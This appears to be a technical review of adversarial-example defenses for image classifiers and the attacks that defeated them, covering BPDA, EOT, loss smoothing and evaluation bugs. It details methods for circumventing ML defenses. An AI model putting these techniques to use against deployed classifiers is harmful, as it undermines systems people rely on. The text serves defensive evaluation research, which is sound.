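Buckman and colleagues couldn't run ordinary gradient descent on the code, so they designed an attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It gives each pixel an adjustable score for every level within the budget. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network receives the weighted average of the corresponding codes. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attack can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to them. At the end, each pixel takes the level with the highest score.

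For the pixel of 0.68, the choice is between six ones and seven. If the two options have equal scores, the seventh digit of the code is one half, which never occurs in a real pixel's code. The network's response to this blend may not reliably predict its response to either real code. Athalye and colleagues did not analyse in detail why LS-PGA was weak, but consistent with this explanation, their own attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective when the network received a smooth approximation of the code instead of the real one.

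They used BPDA with this stand-in for the code:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

This turns each digit into a ramp that is zero up to its threshold and then rises with a slope of 1. For a pixel of 0.66, the values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. The paper describes the thermometer code as the floor of these values, but that must be a slip, because rounding them down would make all ten zero. Rounding them up gives the correct code, 1111110000. The slip doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slopes of the ramps.

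The slopes are a crude approximation. At 0.66, a small rise in brightness can switch on only the seventh digit, but the stand-in's ramp for that digit is still flat, so the digit adds nothing to the gradient. The first five digits do add to it, even though a small change can't affect them. Still, the gradient apparently points in the right direction often enough for the attack to work.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, a thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training had 50% accuracy against LS-PGA and 0% against BPDA. Even with a budget of 0.015, BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1%. Athalye and colleagues found no measurable improvement over a standard network without the encoding.

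### Training against the wrong attack

Buckman and colleagues' most impressive claim in the original paper was that combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. They trained the network on adversarial examples from seven steps of LS-PGA.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the figure of about 80% accuracy when they attacked with LS-PGA. Accuracy fell to 30% with BPDA. In the same study, a network adversarially trained on ordinary pixels kept 47% accuracy, so the network would have been more robust without the encoding.

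Athalye and colleagues blame the attack used in training. LS-PGA produced easier adversarial examples than PGD on ordinary pixels does, and the network learned to resist those easier examples. This training still helped somewhat, since accuracy under attack was 30%, compared with 0% for the encoded network with ordinary training.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the encoding and the training attack, so it can't show how much each contributed. Training an encoded network against BPDA would separate the two effects.

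The original evaluation already contained evidence that its white-box attack, LS-PGA, was too weak. Buckman and colleagues also built adversarial examples on an adversarially trained network without the encoding and tested them on the encoded network. These examples reduced its accuracy to 67%, whereas LS-PGA, which was designed for the encoding, reduced it only to 80%. LS-PGA had therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 13% of the test images.

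The robust accuracy was at most 67%, and taking the better of the two attacks for each image might have lowered that further. But 67% would still have been a record at the time. The transfer test was good evidence that the gradient attack was flawed, but it didn't reliably show how badly.

### Cleaning the image first

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) kept the network's usual input format and tried to remove the attacker's changes from the image. They applied a transformation g to an image x before passing it to a classifier h, so the output was h(g(x)). They wanted g to be "complex, non-differentiable, and potentially stochastic" so that the system would be hard to attack even for someone who knew both g and h. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) later listed the same transformations as examples of gradient obfuscation.

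"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" tested five transformations on ImageNet. One, random cropping and rescaling, is differentiable once the crop is fixed. Each of the other four has a step that blocks the derivative or makes it hard to compute.

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel with fewer brightness levels. Guo and colleagues reduced images to 3 bits per colour channel, which gives eight levels. This rounding has no usable derivative, as in the staircase example.

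JPEG compression splits the image into small blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a sum of wave patterns. This step is linear and has a usable derivative. JPEG then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number and rounds the result, and the rounding has a slope of zero. Faint patterns often round to zero and disappear, so compression might remove a small attack. Guo and colleagues used a quality setting of 75 out of 100.

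Total variance minimization drops half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. The rebuilt image z is the solution of

minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where M is 1 for the pixels that remain and 0 for the others, so the first term keeps z close to the surviving pixels. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. A small, noisy change adds a lot to this sum, so the minimization tends to smooth it away. The difficulty for an attacker is that z has no simple formula to differentiate. A solver finds it through many iterations, and the random choice of pixels changes the problem each time. Strictly, this derivative is awkward to compute rather than zero, since the problem is convex and its solution usually changes gradually with x.

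Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches of other photographs. For each part of the image, the method searches a database of a million clean patches for the nearest matches, takes one of them, and trims the overlaps to hide the seams. The randomized version picks one of the ten nearest patches at random. Choosing a patch has no usable derivative, because a small change to the input either leaves the choice the same or swaps in a different patch. Quilting is attractive as a defense because no pixel in the finished picture comes from the attacker.

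### Why "no change" is a good enough derivative

All four transformations have to keep the image recognisable, or the classifier would fail on ordinary photographs too. So g(x) is usually close to x, as the simplest form of BPDA requires.

Bit-depth reduction has a slope of zero on every step, but over several steps its output rises by about as much as its input. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its derivative is roughly right over several steps, though wrong at any one point. The same reasoning applies to the wave strengths in JPEG, as long as they don't all round to zero.

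The identity function approximates total variance minimization and quilting less closely. Total variance minimization removes fine texture, so the identity function exaggerates the effect of fine changes. Quilting replaces every pixel, but the chosen patch still tends to be bright where the input is bright. BPDA can tolerate a fair amount of this error because the real transformation still runs at every step.

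### An attacker who didn't know about the defense

Guo and colleagues criticised earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows how it works. But in their experiments the attacker never knew about the transformation. In the harder of their two settings, called gray-box, the attacker had the network's weights and used the network alone to compute adversarial images. The images then passed through the transformation before classification.

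This is close to using the identity function in both directions, because the attacker acts as though g(x) were x. Against networks trained on transformed images, it worked well when g(x) was close to x. Guo and colleagues found that bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defenses in this setting. Total variance minimization kept between 31% and 48% accuracy, depending on the attack, compared with about 66% without an attack. Quilting kept between 31% and 40%, compared with about 70%. The attacker's changes had an average Euclidean length equal to 6% of the image's.

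Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was especially important, and recommended transformations that were both random and non-differentiable. They listed differentiability as a disadvantage of adversarial training because it lets an attacker use standard gradient methods. In their comparison, quilting kept 34.54% accuracy against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, while a network from Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training kept 1.84%. This seemed to support their recommendation, but DeepFool used the gradient of the whole adversarially trained system and only part of the quilting system, a difference they acknowledged favoured their own defenses.

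Athalye and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG using BPDA with the identity function, and combined BPDA with EOT against total variance minimization and quilting. They allowed changes of only 1% of the image's length, the smallest change tested in the original paper, where the strongest defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy. The new attack reduced the strongest defense to 0%. It also succeeded every time at the harder task of making the classifier output a particular wrong class that they had picked at random.

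The defense might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact quilting process, a possibility noted after correspondence with its designers. That may well be true, but the added protection would depend on keeping the process secret, including which patches are in the database.

*Keep It Real* recounts another attack, from 2017, in which Shin and Song bypassed the JPEG defense entirely by writing a differentiable version of JPEG and using its gradient.

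Papers that relied on faulty gradients were still being published long after these attacks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, a defense accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. Carlini found clear signs of gradient masking and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described, but the new code also had a bug. When Carlini changed one more line, accuracy fell below the baseline.

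### Compression by neural networks

More recent defenses replace JPEG with learned compression, in which one neural network turns the image into a compact code and another rebuilds the image from that code. *Keep It Real* placed several of these compression models in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers and attacked the combined systems.

Compression models differ in what they try to preserve. Distortion is the average difference between an image and its reconstruction. Realism is how closely the reconstructions, taken together, resemble natural images. A model that minimises only distortion may turn distant leaves into a blur, while a model with high realism fills in plausible leaves that weren't in the photograph. The usual training loss combines the two goals with the number of bits in the code:

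loss = bits + λ · distortion − β · realism

Raising β makes the output more realistic. Users can change β in the CRDR model without retraining, so the team could compare low and high realism in the same network. Hyperprior, another model in the study, is optimized only for low distortion.

The team attacked each system in several ways. The simplest attack ignored the compression. Another followed the gradient through the compression model. Two versions of BPDA replaced that gradient with the gradient of a simpler or learned substitute, either the identity function or a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate the compression model. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier behind each model at a budget of 8/255. For JPEG, the gradient comes from a smoothed version of the JPEG algorithm.

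| Compression model | No attack | Attack ignoring compression | Model's gradient, 10 steps | Identity stand-in | U-Net stand-in | Model's gradient, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 79.18% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 1.52% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 6.46% |

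The last column comes from a smaller sample of 5,000 images, so Hyperprior's accuracy there can be slightly higher than in the first column.

Hyperprior is an extreme case of masking. Its own gradient was useless to an attacker even after 400 steps, while ignoring the compression cut accuracy to 27.16% and using the U-Net stand-in cut it to almost zero. The identity function also worked well, probably because a model that minimises distortion returns something very close to its input. *Keep It Real* doesn't identify the operation that causes the masking, but an obvious candidate is the rounding that learned compression models normally apply to their compact codes.

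With high-realism CRDR, the identity function did only a little better than ignoring the compression, probably because the compression model invents detail. If the model replaces the leaves in a photograph, g(x) can look natural and still differ from x in thousands of pixels, so the assumption that g(x) is close to x no longer holds.

### Fifty rounds of JPEG

An earlier paper from the same team had claimed that compressing an image repeatedly makes the defense stronger. *Keep It Real* tested this claim with JPEG. After 50 rounds of compression, the classifier was right on 69.92% of ordinary images. An attack that followed the gradient through all 50 rounds lowered this only to 67.92%. When the team attacked the same 50-round defense but computed the gradient through just one round, accuracy fell to 7.10%. The same attack on a single round of compression left accuracy at 5.50%, so the other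 49 rounds had added almost no robustness.

The team also ran the reverse experiment, removing the compression from the defense but leaving 25 rounds of it in the attacker's gradient calculation. The undefended classifier kept 78.94% accuracy under attack, compared with 80.64% on ordinary images. The apparent robustness depended on how many rounds the attacker differentiated through and hardly at all on how many the defender used.

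### High realism was harder to attack

*Keep It Real* argues that high-realism models have some robustness of their own that gradient masking doesn't explain. The results for CRDR support a modest version of this claim.

CRDR's real gradient was clearly useful for attacks. If CRDR were masking it as badly as Hyperprior, an attack using a stand-in should have beaten one using the real gradient. The U-Net stand-in attack did slightly worse at 8/255, even with 100 steps against the real-gradient attack's 10. When the real-gradient attack also took 100 steps, it reduced high-realism CRDR to 8.86%, far below the U-Net's 26.64%.

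The same comparison shows that ten steps were too few. On the smaller sample, accuracy fell from 24.36% after 10 steps to 10.86% after 50, 7.46% after 200 and 6.46% after 400, and had not levelled off. In the study's main comparison, this model kept 21.18% accuracy against an adaptive attack that also used only ten steps. That attack runs the high-realism defense forwards but takes its gradient from the same model at a lower realism setting. A much longer run of ordinary PGD removed most of the accuracy that the study's adaptive attacks left. Combining the lower-realism gradient with 400 steps might remove more.

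Realism still made a difference after 400 steps. At 8/255, high-realism CRDR had 6.46% accuracy and the low-realism version had 1.52%. At 4/255, the figures were 19.22% and 7.68%. Part of the gap arises because the low-realism version makes more mistakes on ordinary images, but a gap remains after adjusting for this. At 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its original accuracy and the low-realism version kept 17%.

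The team offers two further arguments against masking, but neither is decisive. They measured how much the loss varied around attacked images and found similar standard deviations at high and low realism (0.316 and 0.334), which suggests that realism doesn't add masking. But the bare classifier's figure was 0.054, so both versions of CRDR have a much rougher loss surface than the network they protect. The team also argues that, because CRDR fails at large budgets, its accuracy at small ones is probably genuine. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an attack with a poor gradient can succeed at a large budget and still miss adversarial examples at a small one. In the appendix, the team accepts that CRDR causes some masking. When the defense applied CRDR repeatedly, the attack worked better if it computed its gradient through fewer rounds than the defense used.

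Adversarial training gave much better results in the same study. Eleven of the best ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness, kept between 39% and 51% accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255. Adding high-realism CRDR lowered the accuracy of all eleven, both with and without an attack. The team suggests that compression may discard details that these models had learned to rely on. They did not test compression models based on diffusion, which produce the most realistic images, because attacking them would have taken too much computing time.

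## k-winners-take-all, an activation function full of jumps

Thermometer encoding introduces jumps before the network, where an attacker can replace the encoding with a smooth approximation. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) put jumps inside the network, at every activation function. They believed that an accurate classifier always has some adversarial examples, so they tried to make these hard to find rather than eliminate them.

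An activation function processes a layer's outputs before they go on to the next layer. ReLU, the usual choice, treats each number separately and zeroes only the negative ones. The k-winners-take-all function, or k-WTA, compares all the numbers in the layer and keeps only the k largest:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

Because layers differ in size, Xiao and colleagues set k as a fixed fraction of the layer, the sparsity ratio γ. With γ = 0.1, a tenth of the units keep their values. The rest of the network stays the same, and the change adds little computation.

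### When two units swap places

Suppose a layer produces y = (3.00, 2.01, 1.99, 0.50) and k is 2. The function outputs (3.00, 2.01, 0, 0). If the next layer computes a score with weights (1, 1, 3, 1), the score is 3.00 + 2.01 = 5.01.

Now suppose a slight change to the image lowers the second number by t and raises the third by t. With t = 0.02, the layer produces (3.00, 1.99, 2.01, 0.50). The third unit replaces the second among the winners, and the score is 3.00 + 3 × 2.01 = 9.03.

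Nearly all of this increase happens at t = 0.01, where both units equal 2.00 and swap places. In general, when unit j replaces unit i, the score jumps by

(wⱼ − wᵢ) · y*

where y* is the value they share at that moment. Here the jump is (3 − 1) × 2.00 = 4. It is just as large if t moves only from slightly below 0.01 to slightly above it.

Before the swap, the score is 5.01 − t, so its slope is −1. An attacker who wants a higher score and follows this slope will make t smaller, which gains 0.02 at t = −0.02 but misses the jump of 4 that comes from making t larger. The slope is correct, but only before the swap. A ReLU layer would have kept all four numbers, giving a score of 11.48 + 2t, and an attacker following that slope would have made t larger.

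### Why the jumps don't prevent training

As long as the same units win in every layer, a k-WTA network is a linear function of the image. When the winners change, the network switches to a different linear function, and its output jumps because the two functions don't meet at the boundary. ReLU networks are also made of linear pieces, but their pieces join up.

Xiao and colleagues proved a theorem about how close these edges are. It concerns a single layer with random weights, as at the start of training. Brightening the whole image by a constant factor doesn't change which units win, so the theorem counts only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the image. If the layer is wide enough, then almost certainly every image beyond a given distance has a different set of winners. The required number of units grows in proportion to

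(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

where m is the number of pixel values and β is the squared length of the perpendicular change divided by the squared length of the image. Wider layers therefore guarantee a swap after a smaller change.

The guarantee doesn't cover the networks in the experiments. Changing every pixel by 0.031, when pixel values are typically around 0.5, gives a β of about 0.004. For a CIFAR-10 image with γ = 0.1, the guarantee then requires about 120 million units, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for such images has about 65,000. The team's plots of the loss around test images are better evidence for dense jumps, since they are jagged for k-WTA and much smoother for ReLU.

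Training also follows a gradient, but with respect to the weights, and changing the weights can also change which units win. A second theorem helps explain why training still works. In a sufficiently wide layer, different training images have winners that don't overlap, so adjusting the weights for one image hardly affects the others. In practice there is some overlap, but the training loss adds up many images, so a jump in one makes little difference to the total. Training slowed down when few units were active. For ordinary training at γ = 0.1, the team started at 0.2 and gradually lowered the ratio.

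A smaller γ makes the jumps larger, because the k-th largest value is higher when fewer units win, but the theorem suggests that it also makes them less frequent. Robust accuracy peaked at a γ of about 0.1.

The table gives the team's CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at a budget of 0.031. The white-box column shows results for the most successful of four attacks, and the transfer attack used a separate VGG-19 network.

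| Network | No attack | White-box attacks | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

k-WTA also beat ReLU under white-box attack with other training methods and network designs.

Xiao and colleagues knew about the attacks on obfuscated gradients and gave two reasons why k-WTA was different. BPDA needs a smooth approximation, and they knew of none for a k-WTA network. They argued that even if one existed for the activation function, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up. They also checked for one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, and didn't find it. Even against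 adversarial examples built on an independently trained copy of the same network, accuracy was 71.2% with ordinary training and 67.2% with adversarial training, well above the white-box figures.

### A correct gradient for a very small region

The k-WTA gradient exists everywhere except exactly on an edge, where an image almost never lies, and software computes it correctly. The paper's description of the gradient as undefined is true only on those edges. PGD moves at every step, unlike on the staircase, but it crosses edges whose jumps are not reflected in the gradient it follows. Counting zero gradients, which exposed the problem in the ballot readers, would not reveal this one.

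Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-examined the defense in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40 and saw that the loss fluctuated wildly and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit as they moved an image in a random direction, changing it by at most 0.1%. Even over this tiny distance, the gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to another level, and later jumped again. A single step of the original PGD attack was 0.003, about three times the width of the whole plot.

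When an attack finds adversarial examples by chance, its success also depends on which image it returns. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the last image it reached, even if that image failed and an earlier one had succeeded. The last image is usually among the best when the loss is smooth, but an attack on a jagged loss could discard many successes. Xiao and colleagues used an earlier version of Foolbox, one of these libraries, so the flaw may not have affected their results.

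The comparison with transfer attacks was also weak evidence, according to the re-evaluation. Two networks with the same design but different initial weights can differ greatly internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a poor white-box attack can beat them. The original tests included no attack that queried the defended network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that, if the claims were right, k-WTA would be the first defense whose gradient masking worked against both white-box and black-box attacks.

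### Averaging over nearby images

Suppose an image is a single number, and its loss is a sawtooth that falls by 0.002 over every stretch of 0.001, then jumps up by 0.005. The slope is −2 wherever it exists, so PGD moves left. But each stretch and jump together raise the loss by 0.003, so an attacker who compares losses over longer distances can find that the loss rises to the right at an average rate of 3.

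We can remove the jumps by replacing the loss at each point with its average over the interval within 0.005 on either side. The slope of this averaged loss is the original loss at the right end of the interval minus the original loss at the left end, divided by the interval's length, which gives 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. This slope has the correct sign.

In a real network, the jumps go both up and down, and many cancel out in the average. The network should still have a trend, since it classifies 89.3% of new photographs correctly and so must respond fairly consistently to what is in them.

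An attacker can't average over every nearby image when there are thousands of pixels, but random sampling gives an estimate. If δ is random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel, the gradient of the averaged loss is

∇ₓ E[L(x + δ)] = E[(L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) · δ] / 2σ²

The right-hand side uses only values of the loss, so it includes the effect of every jump between the two points. A single pair of points gives the attacker little information, because δ has 3,072 components and the pair provides only one difference in loss.

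*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used 20,000 random changes per step, with a standard deviation of 8/255, for 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. The ordinary k-WTA network's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's fell from about 50% to 0.16%.

The published description of the attack is inconsistent. The text proposes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the loss, but the printed formula averages the network's own gradients at the sampled points. *Beware the Black-Box* took it to be a white-box attack. On the sawtooth, only the version that uses loss differences works, because every gradient there is −2 and so is their average. Averaging gradients can do better in a k-WTA network, because the slope changes as different units win, but it still leaves out the jumps.

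With either method, the attacker smooths the finished network as a whole and doesn't need a stand-in within each layer. This avoids the errors that Xiao and colleagues expected to build up from layer to layer.

The result for the adversarially trained network also suggests that k-WTA undid most of the benefit of adversarial training. The ReLU version kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but probably wouldn't bring it anywhere near 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, the likely cause is the attack used in training. Xiao and colleagues generated their training examples with eight steps of PGD, which would often have produced weak adversarial examples on such a jagged loss.

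### Smoothing as a general method

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) showed how to add this idea to any gradient attack. The method is based on the Weierstrass transform, which smooths a function by averaging it with Gaussian weights. At each step, the paper's version of PGD averages the gradients at 16 random points around the current image. On CIFAR-10, this attack lowered a k-WTA network's accuracy to 30.7%, from 48.2% under ordinary 100-step PGD. It also lowered the accuracy of Anti-Adversaries, a defense that puts a discontinuous layer in front of the classifier, from 43.6% to 25.9%.

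This differs from EOT, which recomputes the gradient at the same image. A k-WTA network has no randomness, so every repetition would give the same gradient, and the attacker has to supply the noise by changing the image. The two methods are easy to confuse. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, calls its attack on a k-WTA network EOT.

The sampled points must also be far enough from the image under attack to fall on more than the same few linear pieces, because otherwise the average smooths nothing. But they must be close enough to remain similar to that image. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that a standard deviation of about 0.05 worked best on their normalised images.

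Their 30.7% is far above the 0.16% in the earlier re-evaluation. The networks may not be identical, but their attack was also much weaker, using 16 points instead of 20,000. The team chose 16 because the gains levelled off there in tests on randomised defenses. The attack also averaged gradients, which leaves out the jumps. The team's mathematical guarantee for the smoothed loss assumes a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and k-WTA breaks this assumption at every jump. The 30.7% is therefore a loose upper bound, and much of it may not be real robustness.

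The same study tested ZOO, a finite-difference attack, which left the k-WTA network with 70.2% accuracy, or 64.5% with smoothing. ZOO did worse than PGD in both cases. Eustratiadis and colleagues explain that a rough loss makes finite differences misleading too, much as the staircase did when the two points were too close together.

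## Random pruning, resizing and padding

Random defenses, unlike k-WTA, give the attacker a different gradient on every run. Of two such defenses from ICLR 2018, one switched off random network units and the other randomly changed the image's size and position. Both did well in their original tests, but later attacks reduced their accuracy to almost 0%. The attack that first seemed to break the pruning defense had been run against a faulty implementation of it.

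### A lottery among the units

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues took the idea for *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) from game theory. If a defender always uses the same network, the attacker can tailor a change in the input to that network. In many such games, the best strategy is to choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

Their defense holds a lottery in every layer. A unit with activation hⱼ wins any single draw with probability

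pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The defense makes r draws and puts each winner back before the next. It sets every unit that never won to zero. It divides the activation of each remaining unit by that unit's chance of winning at least once, which is

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

Suppose a layer has activations of 6, 3, 1 and 0, and r is 4. The first three units survive with probabilities of 97%, 76% and 34%. The third unit outputs zero about two thirds of the time and 1/0.34 ≈ 2.9 otherwise, which averages to its original value of 1. Because every unit keeps its original value on average, the pruned network behaves much like the original, and a defender can add pruning to a trained network without retraining it.

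Dhillon and colleagues tested pruning on a ResNet-20 that classified 89.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They set r to the number of units in each layer and averaged the output over several runs. Pruning lowered accuracy without an attack to 83.3%. Their attacks already averaged the gradient over random prunings, using 100 for the fast gradient sign method and ten per step for an iterative attack. When the iterative attack could change each pixel value by up to four brightness levels, it reduced the original network's accuracy to 31.0% but the pruned network's only to 76.7%.

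But when Dhillon and colleagues computed the iterative attack on the original network and applied the result to the pruned one, accuracy fell to 50.8%. This transfer attack lowered accuracy 26 points further than the white-box attack did. They explained that attacks on the pruned network were noisier and took more computation, which is close to a description of gradient masking. They also noticed that the single-step attack improved as it averaged over more random draws. Adding random noise to the weights or activations gave no protection, and they left open the question of why pruning did.

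### 12,528 versions of one picture

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed a defense that randomizes the image without changing the network. It resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position on a black 331 by 331 square. An image of width s fits in (331 − s + 1)² positions, so the 32 possible sizes give 12,528 combinations of size and position. On test images that an Inception v3 network had classified correctly without the defense, its accuracy with the defense was 97.3%.

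Xie and colleagues considered three attackers: one that didn't know about the defense, one that attacked a single fixed pattern, and one that attacked 21 fixed patterns at once. They ruled out an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible". The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception v3 against the weakest and strongest of the three.

| Attack | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attacker using 21 patterns |
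|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 10 brightness levels | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 96.9% | 62.9% |

A version of the defense that added an adversarially trained network also took second place in a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, according to the contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). That version scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, while the adversarially trained network scored 0.773 without the random layers.

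### Why one draw misleads

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, and noise can easily flip a sign. Suppose that the gradient for one pixel averages 0.1 over all the random choices a defense can make, and that single draws scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker should brighten the pixel. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the average of k draws has the right sign with probability

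Φ(0.1 · √k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every pixel is like this one and their noise is independent, we can also work out how much a step raises the loss, compared with a step that gets every sign right.

| Draws averaged | Chance of the correct sign | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

With one draw, the attacker pushes 54% of the pixels the right way and 46% the wrong way, so most of the effect cancels. Averaging the gradient over 400 draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), makes the step nearly as good as one without noise.

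An attacker can also average over steps. Suppose PGD takes 400 small steps with one random draw each, the underlying gradient stays the same, and each step moves a given pixel the right way 54% of the time. Ignoring the perturbation budget, the pixel's net movement after 400 steps is in the right direction with a probability of about 94%. A long, ordinary PGD attack can therefore overcome a moderate amount of noise.

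### Overfitting to 21 patterns

Carlini and Wagner's attack cut accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns it used, but only to 62.9% when the defense drew new ones. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values that the attacker can adjust, which is more than enough to fool the model on 21 patterns without finding a change that works on patterns in general. Machine learning models overfit small training sets in the same way.

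The single-step attack uses only one gradient, so it had little chance to overfit to the 21 patterns. It left 30.4% accuracy on those patterns and 32.8% on new ones. Although it was the crudest of the three attacks, it produced the lowest accuracy in the evaluation of Inception v3. A single-step attack beating iterative ones is a warning sign of gradient masking, but this comparison isn't clean because DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest successful change instead of using up a fixed budget.

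Attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a model are weaker against a random defense, because they stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can push the image back. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) showed this by adding random noise to images that had already fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy rose from 0.8% to 74.6% on images made with DeepFool, an attack of this kind, but stayed at 0% on images made with PGD, which keeps raising the loss after it has fooled the network.

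An experiment by Xie and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They reduced the defense to four patterns, which differed only in which corner of a slightly larger square held the picture. The attacker used three of them and the defense used the fourth. Accuracy on Inception v3 was 97.2% against DeepFool and 70.2% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. They concluded that even a one-pixel shift was an effective defense. But attacking four patterns is computationally feasible, so the size of the pattern set can't explain these high scores.

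Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at every step of the attack and averaged the gradients, so the attack could not overfit to any one pattern. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though the perturbation budget of 0.031 was smaller than the ten brightness levels used for the original figure. For every image, the model output the wrong class that the team had chosen.

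The attack counted as successful only if the defended network got the image wrong ten times out of ten. An image that fools the network on 80% of draws would pass this test only about 11% of the time. The attack passed on every image, so the changes it found must work on nearly all 12,528 patterns.

### Breaking the pruning defense took two attempts

Athalye and colleagues attacked pruning in much the same way, averaging ten draws per step. They first had to fix exploding gradients, caused by dividing by q, which is close to zero for units with tiny activations. Accuracy then fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. It was still below 10% under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

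Their explanation was that Dhillon and colleagues had tested only a single gradient step, where one random draw gives a poor direction. The March 2018 version of the pruning paper doesn't fit this explanation, since it includes an iterative attack that also averages ten draws per step.

Two years later, one author from each side, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, which reported that the 2018 attack had run against a weakened copy of the defense. The copy classified each image from a single run, while the original averaged many runs. Carlini, who wrote the copy, had doubled the number of random draws that select which units to keep, to get back to the published accuracy of about 83%. With more draws, fewer units drop out, so the copy was less random than the real defense.

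Against a correct version, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong class less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps at a budget of 0.031. Adversarial examples built on the unpruned network did so 70% of the time, the same warning sign as in the original paper.

Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA. They kept the pruning in the forward pass but left it out of the backward pass, so each gradient came from the unpruned network. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. The unpruned network is a suitable substitute because dividing by q keeps each unit's average output at its original value. Its gradient contains no noise from the random pruning, so the attacker doesn't have to average gradients to remove it.

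The 2018 verdict on pruning was therefore right, although the evidence for it was wrong, because averaging ten draws doesn't break the real defense. Dhillon and Carlini remark that needing a different setting should have alerted the attackers to their mistake, and that the mistake was found only because both teams had released their code.

### When a coin flip really helps

None of this refutes the argument from game theory that randomness can make a defense more robust. Suppose an attacker can make only two changes to an image, a and b, and that classifier 1 fails only on a and classifier 2 only on b. The attacker always wins if the defender uses the same classifier every time, but wins only half the time if the defender flips a coin to pick the classifier after the attacker has chosen a change. This robustness is real because no single change fools both classifiers, so even perfect gradients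 wouldn't help the attacker do better.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), by Pinot and co-authors, proves that for any deterministic defense, some simple random mixture of classifiers does better. The method adds a second classifier on which good attacks against the first one fail. But the second classifier has weaknesses of its own and gives the attacker more changes to choose from. The proof also covers only attackers who are penalized for the changes they make, which *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) calls regularized adversaries.

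The 2021 paper also shows that when both sides may randomize, the game has no duality gap, meaning that the defender does no worse by committing to a mixture before the attacker moves than by moving second. Therefore, there are mixtures from which neither side could gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

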